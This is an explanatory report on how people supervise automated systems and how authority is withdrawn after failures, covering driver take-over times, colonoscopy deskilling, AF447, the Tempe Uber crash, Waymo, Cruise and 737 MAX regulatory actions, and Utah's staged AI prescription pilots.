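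The loss after a breakdown was much larger, at −0.90, when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That figure appears to come from only two experiments, but a plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose an action must keep track of the situation. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students new to the task. The results therefore show what happens to attention and awareness within hours, but are very little evidence of how skills fade over years. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

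There is far more research on how quickly drivers take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a warning or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

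| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at another task, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second take-over in the same experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible warning instead of a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in 2.72 seconds. Warning times should not be based on this average, because the drivers who crash are the unusually slow ones, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal curve, which has the long tail typical of reaction times. About one driver in 120 would then need more than 7 seconds, which would happen constantly in a system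 used by a million people.

Almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants usually expect something to happen. Most were also short compared with months of daily commuting. Real drivers who have stopped expecting trouble may well be slower to take over.

A successful take-over also requires more than speed. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and steer the wrong way. Liang (2025) notes that drivers with a longer warning generally take over later but perform better. They seem to use the extra seconds to look around first.

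### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a tool in late 2021. Once the centres had the tool, they switched it on or off depending on the day. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

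The 19 doctors had practised for 8 to 39 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to find adenomas, especially as they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. If the AI caused the drop, it more likely reduced their effort or attention than their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

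The AI may not have caused the drop. When doctors used it during the same months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the old rate of 28.4%. Trials have usually found that the tools help, so the lower rate may reflect a change in the patients. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

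A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

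The Norwegian trial is stronger in some ways, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed doctors for longer. Its results for experienced doctors make a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely, although the two studies counted different things and used different AI tools. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. For now, the claim that AI quickly makes expert doctors worse rests on one study with a plausible alternative explanation. Neither study tested the effects of AI after ten years, or on doctors who have never worked without it.

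### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the copilots mainly had to keep it steady until the readings returned. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls at once. He moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, and raised the nose by up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. This is much like the overshooting Bainbridge had predicted.

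His colleague saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and lost speed. The airspeed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 an alarm warned that the aircraft was about to stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he continued to raise it. The alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

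The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The computers then rejected the speed readings as invalid, which silenced the stall alarm. When the pilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the readings became valid and the alarm started again, so the right action may have looked like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

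The pilot responded almost immediately, so a measure of take-over time would count this as a success, but he misunderstood the situation and mishandled the aircraft. The two copilots had 2,936 and 6,547 flight hours, but on long flights the autopilot does nearly all of the flying. In the previous month the pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours and made one landing. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. A second and then a third pilot in the cockpit did not help, because none of them worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

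The crash had other causes besides lack of practice. The investigators made 41 safety recommendations to authorities, on subjects including cockpit design, simulators and how airlines learn from earlier incidents. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, the court held that they could have prevented the disaster by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the tubes and inadequate training. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that both companies said they would appeal.

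### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what happened from the car's records.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
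| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software keeps changing its classification, and each change discards the record of her movement. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises a bicycle in the car's path but waits one second before acting. |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down. |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver takes the steering wheel. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver braked less than a second later.

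Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard. They relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever their software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

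The safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone and had been looking down for about a third of the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But this driver had covered the same route 73 times, and Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The company filmed its drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

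The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The Paris court took nearly the opposite view and convicted the companies. Holding only the supervisor responsible gives a company little reason to fix a job that most people would eventually do badly.

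### Why the middle stages can be the most dangerous

The risk of a supervised machine depends on how often it needs rescuing and how often the supervisor fails to rescue it. As the machine improves, it needs rescuing less often, but the supervisor may fail in a larger share of those cases. The figures below are invented to show how this could work for a car.

| Miles between failures | Failures the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
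|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 | 2 million |

The second car fails a hundred times less often than the first but crashes twice as often, because its driver has stopped watching. Only the third fails rarely enough to make up for an inattentive driver. Whether a real product also becomes more dangerous before it becomes safer depends on how quickly drivers' attention falls as the machine improves, which developers can't learn from its failure rate alone.

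In about 2012, Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, and the employees' attention fell quickly. They had promised to watch the road, but cameras in the cars recorded people looking at their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. Google, whose project later became Waymo, dropped the system and decided to build cars that wouldn't need a driver to take over. In 2017 Ford said it would also skip Level 3, after reports that its engineers had dozed off during tests.

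These companies went through the middle stages in development but did not sell them as products. Waymo still uses test drivers, so the problem of taking over in time is confined to paid staff, whom managers can train, watch and relieve after a few hours. The Tempe crash shows that these safeguards work only if the company applies them.

The evidence that the middle stages make driving safer is weak, though supporters argue that a driver and a machine can cover for each other's mistakes, and that the benefits arrive years before driverless cars reach most places. In 2024 IIHS and its sister institute reported on Nissan and BMW systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches. They found no convincing evidence that these systems prevent crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevent. Tesla publishes much lower crash rates for its supervised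 system than for ordinary driving, but its figures don't fully account for differences in roads, cars and drivers.

These results do not show that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on. Safety probably depends most on what drivers do with their freed attention. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that automation made drivers less aware of their surroundings when they were busy with something else.

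Crashes often fit Bainbridge's argument. US regulators reviewing crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot found 59 in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 with ten seconds or more. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. Crash records leave out the times a driver did step in, so they can't show how often supervision fails, but they do show that drivers can miss obvious hazards.

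### How well the remedies work

Many cars now monitor the driver. Older systems check only for a hand on the wheel, which a driver can easily keep there while reading a phone. Cameras that track the eyes are better, though they can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. IIHS rated 14 supervised systems in 2024 and found only one acceptable and 11 poor. It also found that drivers learned the timing of a car's reminders and did other things between them. Monitoring probably prevents the worst cases, such as sleeping, if the car responds at once by slowing down or refusing to continue. Recordings that nobody watches, as at Uber, don't make the trip in progress any safer.

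Practising by hand is the most direct way to keep skills from fading. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulators if that was impractical. Since Air France 447, American and European regulators have required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and other upsets. But instructors can only simulate faults they know about, so crews also need general strategies for situations nobody has predicted. Practice may do little to keep operators attentive. If the AI did cause the drop in Poland, it did so even though doctors still worked without it about half of the time. Yuichi Mori, who took part in both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

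Ordinary drivers get almost no such training. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people took back control one second faster on their second attempt, which suggests that even one rehearsal may help. But part of the gain may have come from expecting another emergency, and that expectation would wear off.

Longer warnings help when the machine can detect the problem early. Earlier reviews of the research concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least about 7 seconds, and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit or the end of its operating domain, but not of a tyre that falls off the lorry in front. It also can't warn the driver of a fault it doesn't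 detect. Uber's software had been tracking Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that the driver needed to intervene.

When a failure is sudden, the machine has to reach a safe state without human help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure could become dangerous within seconds, she said, the response had to be automatic whatever it cost, and engineers should not build the plant if they couldn't make that response reliable enough. A driverless car that can always pull over meets the requirement to reach safety without help. Automatic landing systems that keep working after a fault meet it for the last seconds of a flight.

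Having the machine bring itself to a safe state is the best remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it is also the most expensive and isn't always possible. An airliner over the ocean, for example, cannot stop. Engineers also have to foresee what a safe state would be, and the machine has to recognise that it is in trouble. People can still contribute where they have time to think, such as by choosing the operating domain or helping a car that has already stopped. Likewise, asking people to approve an AI agent's actions does little good if they have only seconds to understand each request.

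## How is autonomy taken back after a failure?

Even when nobody can step in during the seconds before a crash, people can reduce the machine's authority in the days after it. The mildest way is to narrow the operating domain. In spring 2026, while Waymo worked on a permanent fix for a problem with flooding, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps. A company can also put a human supervisor back in the car or run fewer cars. A regulator can suspend a permit, which sends the company back to an earlier stage of testing, or ground a whole fleet.

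A recall is often less drastic than a grounding. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and fix it for free. If the defect is in software, the company may be able to update every car without taking any of them off the road.

### California bars Waymo from its freeways

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes for seven months before California stopped them. The company described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and this happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars identified closures and responded to them.

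On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes on freeways. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given higher priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Engineers then changed the software to recognise these zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car if it might be inside one. They began installing the update on 16 June, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

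The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's DMV based its order mainly on one case, in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly in front of the traffic to hold it back. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

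Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these events to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both in the following week, so the Burlingame case may be the one Waymo recorded in three entries on 9 November. By either account, the DMV acted within a week.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it restricts both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for general use and one for testing. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

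The order removed freeways from Waymo's driverless operating domain, but the company can still carry passengers on city streets. It also continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which lets it collect evidence there under supervision.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It told Paoletto that it wanted to "evaluate our performance". This was consistent, since the earliest incidents had happened in Phoenix and a fault in shared software could affect cars in other states too. Waymo had now restricted its own freeway driving three times that year.

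Before its cars can return, Waymo must show the DMV that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. Since cars meet few closures, the DMV should measure the evidence in closures rather than miles. By the zero-failure formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than one in 1,000. It can stage some of them on a test track, but its engineers would have to include the kinds of closure that the software mishandled last time.

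Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the closed-lane entries had caused no collisions or injuries. It also points to its low crash rate, which is a good reason to keep the cars on city streets but a weak one for letting them back onto freeways, because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeway miles. Road workers in a closed lane also rely on every car to stay out of it.

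### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the company is still developing the remedy. The other covers intersections where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the software two weeks before it filed that recall.

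| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update finished before the filing |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update installed 16 to 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway driving until an update is ready |
| November 2026 | Misreading people who direct traffic | 4,488 | Update finished before the filing |

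Some early news reports said the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that number is from the June filing. The June recall covered only cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver. Rivers puts the November figure at 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system.

The school-bus recall shows how an update can introduce a fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new way of predicting other road users' behaviour, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school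 bus would now sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Cars passed children getting on and off because the new prediction method interacted badly with the older feature, although each made sense separately.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, without waiting for the next regular release. On 2 December its safety board decided to file a recall, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

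Waymo's cars kept driving throughout. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was still crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and the company declined.

Almost a year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

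This does not prove that the update failed. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the update, and about nine months of school have passed since, so there could have been more violations afterwards than before even if the update had cut their rate by three-quarters. To judge its effect, NHTSA will need to know how often the cars encountered stopped buses, how many violations there were, and whether the later ones have the same cause. But a remedy that leaves cars passing stopped school buses for a year is inadequate in practice, however much it reduces the rate.

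In both this case and that of the construction zones in June, Waymo had a plausible explanation for the original fault and a correction aimed directly at it, but its cars went on making a similar mistake. Explaining past failures is therefore not enough to restore authority. The company also has to show that the updated cars handle new cases correctly, preferably before it removes the restriction.

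### Cruise loses its permits

California used a milder measure against Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, before suspending its permits. In August 2023, after a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after many kinds of crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and seriously injured her. The fallback caused harm because pulling over is unsafe when someone is under the car.

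The next day Cruise's staff met the DMV. The DMV said that they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, relying on the video to show it.

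On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It later admitted that it had also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA, and paid $2 million in federal penalties.

The omission mattered because California relies on companies for most of what it knows about their cars. If a company hides one failure, the regulator also has to doubt its reported mileage, earlier incident reports and safety case. A software fix can address the dragging but can't restore trust in the company's reports. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver and later resumed supervised driving in other states, but it never ran a driverless service again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in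 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic function more authority without reviewing it as carefully as that authority required. The plane's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to bring the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

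MCAS was first designed to act only when the wings met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was pulling hard in a high-speed turn. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the hard-turn condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

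Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots who were expected to counter an unwanted activation did not know the system existed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS's wider authority, though a jury acquitted the only one charged.

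On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely. Their report left out important details, including how they had stopped the problem. The same aircraft took off with another crew the next morning and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA responded with an emergency directive that told pilots how to handle the symptoms but did not name MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, in effect relying on better-informed pilots to take over in time.

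On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the electric motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, one switch disabled only the automatic commands, so pilots could still move the stabiliser electrically. Boeing had changed the switches on the MAX so that either one cut off the motor entirely.

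China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. It did not fly again in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

### How long it took, and why

| Case | First known warning | Withdrawal | Delay | Return |
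|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways, company's first restriction | 11 April 2026 | About 20 April | About 9 days | By 18 May |
| Waymo on freeways, California's order | 11 April 2026 | 11 November | 7 months | Not by early December 2026 |
| Waymo near school buses | 22 September 2025 | None, but an update by 17 November | 56 days | Not applicable |
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 24 October | 22 days | Never |
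| 737 MAX in the United States | 28 October 2018 | 13 March 2019 | 136 days | November 2020 |

The dates depend on what counts as a warning. Cruise's delay would be about two months if counted from the fire engine incident, and the DMV may not have known about the Phoenix incidents in April. Even so, access to information seems to explain much of the difference between the delays. Waymo could restrict freeway driving a day after the May incidents because its cars send it records of what they do. Indonesian engineers had no such record from the crew on 28 October, and California's regulators had only a partial account from Cruise.

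Regulators can depend less on the company by collecting reports from other people. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes the DMV's 2026 rules, which let police cite a driverless car for breaking traffic law. In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA ordered Waymo to report every allegation it knew of that a car had passed a bus that was loading or unloading children, or preparing to. Such a broad definition gives a company less room to leave out cases it considers harmless.

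Somebody must also have the power to act on the information. Austin's school district knew about the danger early but could only ask Waymo to stop, while California's DMV could bar the cars from freeways at once. The FAA had both the power and an alarming estimate of future crashes, but waited for a second accident. A regulator whose only option is to ground everything may wait too long, because a mistaken grounding would be so disruptive. Regulators can act on incomplete evidence more easily if they can restrict one road type or halve a fleet.

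Withdrawing autonomy also requires an earlier way of operating that still works. Waymo's cars can take city streets, and airlines could put some passengers on older 737s. The Ethiopian crew had no such fallback at the speed they were flying. Before granting more authority, engineers can test whether people can still do the job with the new function switched off.

Finally, the operator has to be able to afford the loss. Waymo gave up freeway rides in five areas but kept its main business. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and Cruise lost its only driverless service in California when it was suspended. The more a withdrawal costs, the more reason a company has to play down the warning that would lead to it. Expanding in small steps also helps here, because a company loses less by reversing a step it has not yet built its business on.

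## Have medicine, railways and weapons followed the same steps?

Medicine has followed the same steps fairly closely in Utah, where the number of patients an AI system has treated helps determine how closely doctors must check it. Some railways skipped most of the steps because engineers could remove nearly everything a driver has to watch for. Armed forces let some weapons fire by themselves mainly because people react too slowly, and they have made that decision with little realistic evidence.

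### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment without a visit to a doctor. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The system has a narrow operating domain: it treats only adults without severe acne, chooses from a short list of topical treatments, and must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

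The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how doctors' checks become lighter in stages. The state had already set similar stages for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions.

| Doctors' role | Acne (Nolla Health) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients, two doctors for each | Originally the first 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines |
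| Review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review a sample | At least 10% each month | 5% to 10% each month |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one doctor in the first stage for acne, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's account matches the company's, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

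Nolla needs the state's written approval to move to the next stage. Doctors must have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, no patient may have had a serious adverse event, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop", a rule requiring it to hand the patient to a person. The state has decided in advance how to withdraw the AI's authority. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription.

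### What 100 or 500 patients can show

By the zero-failure formula, seeing no serious mistakes in 100 patients rules out only mistake rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Seeing none in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. Samples this size can expose a system that often chooses the wrong treatment, but they are likely to miss rare harm. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, a sample of 500 would have a 95% chance of including no such cases.

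The agreement target also allows more disagreement than it appears to. If doctors disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. And the first 100 patients may not include the people for whom the system works worst. AI systems that assess skin have often done worse on darker skin, and fewer than 2% of Utah's residents are Black, so the first stage may include only one or two Black patients.

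Doctors also may not know whether the treatment worked. The first stage must last at least four weeks, but acne creams often take two or three months to show their full effect. The first gate therefore tests whether doctors approve of the AI's choices, and seeing those choices first may sway their judgement.

The later monthly samples are a weak way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerous. Doctors who review a random 10% would take ten months on average to come across one. They must also review every case with a reported side effect, so they should find harm much sooner when patients notice it.

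Nolla also has other evidence. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and called the first 100 patients "a chance to do it live". Using a small first stage this way is sensible, because it can reveal blurred photographs or misunderstood questions that a test on existing cases would miss. The value of the 10,000 cases as evidence depends on how the company chose them and whether they resemble those of the people who download the app.

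It would be hard to justify demanding much more for acne creams. A wrong choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and a doctor can change the treatment. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The usual scales of autonomy don't consider whether a mistake can be undone.

### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 with a much longer list of medicines. Its AI may renew any of 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. A patient photographs the old label or bottle, and the AI checks it against a national pharmacy record. The AI then asks the patient about side effects,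 other medicines and recent illnesses, and refers complicated cases to a doctor.

Under the original rule, the whole list of drugs would have moved to the second phase after 250 patients, an average of little more than one patient per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines. This is an improvement, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is poor evidence about antidepressants.

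Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

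Doctronic's AI would fail the acne pilot's 95% standard on the first figure and pass on the second. The second figure is too generous because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted, so a second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

Even if the reviewers agreed with the AI every time, both could be making the same mistake, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a patient's regular doctor may have kidney tests and blood-pressure readings that the pharmacy record lacks. If a kidney problem makes a drug unsafe and the file doesn't mention it, the AI and the reviewer may both approve the drug.

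The reviewers thought 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but the earlier results would be weaker evidence about the tuned system because they came from a more cautious version.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. State officials kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that in such pilots human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. That is true of any plan that gradually removes supervision, and the objection is strongest where the state lacks good evidence about what the reviewers were catching. Doctors who stop making these decisions may also become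 worse at checking them, though the evidence on lost skill is mixed.

The state has not rushed so far, and Doctronic was still in the first phase in August, seven months after it began. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months, but it had no robust evidence that patients benefited.

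Utah can waive state laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Eye screening

The FDA had asked for a different kind of evidence when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. IDx-DR was the first AI system allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

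The company froze the software before testing it at ten primary care sites on 900 people who had diabetes but no known history of the eye disease. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours of training, so the trial tested the whole procedure with the people who would use it. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers used these grades as the correct answers.

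| Measure, among the 819 people with complete results | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with more than mild disease whom the AI detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| People without it whom the AI correctly cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The comparison was stronger than asking doctors whether they agreed with the AI, because the specialists worked independently and graded better images. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, led the published study, but the targets, frozen software and outside graders left less room to interpret the results in the company's favour.

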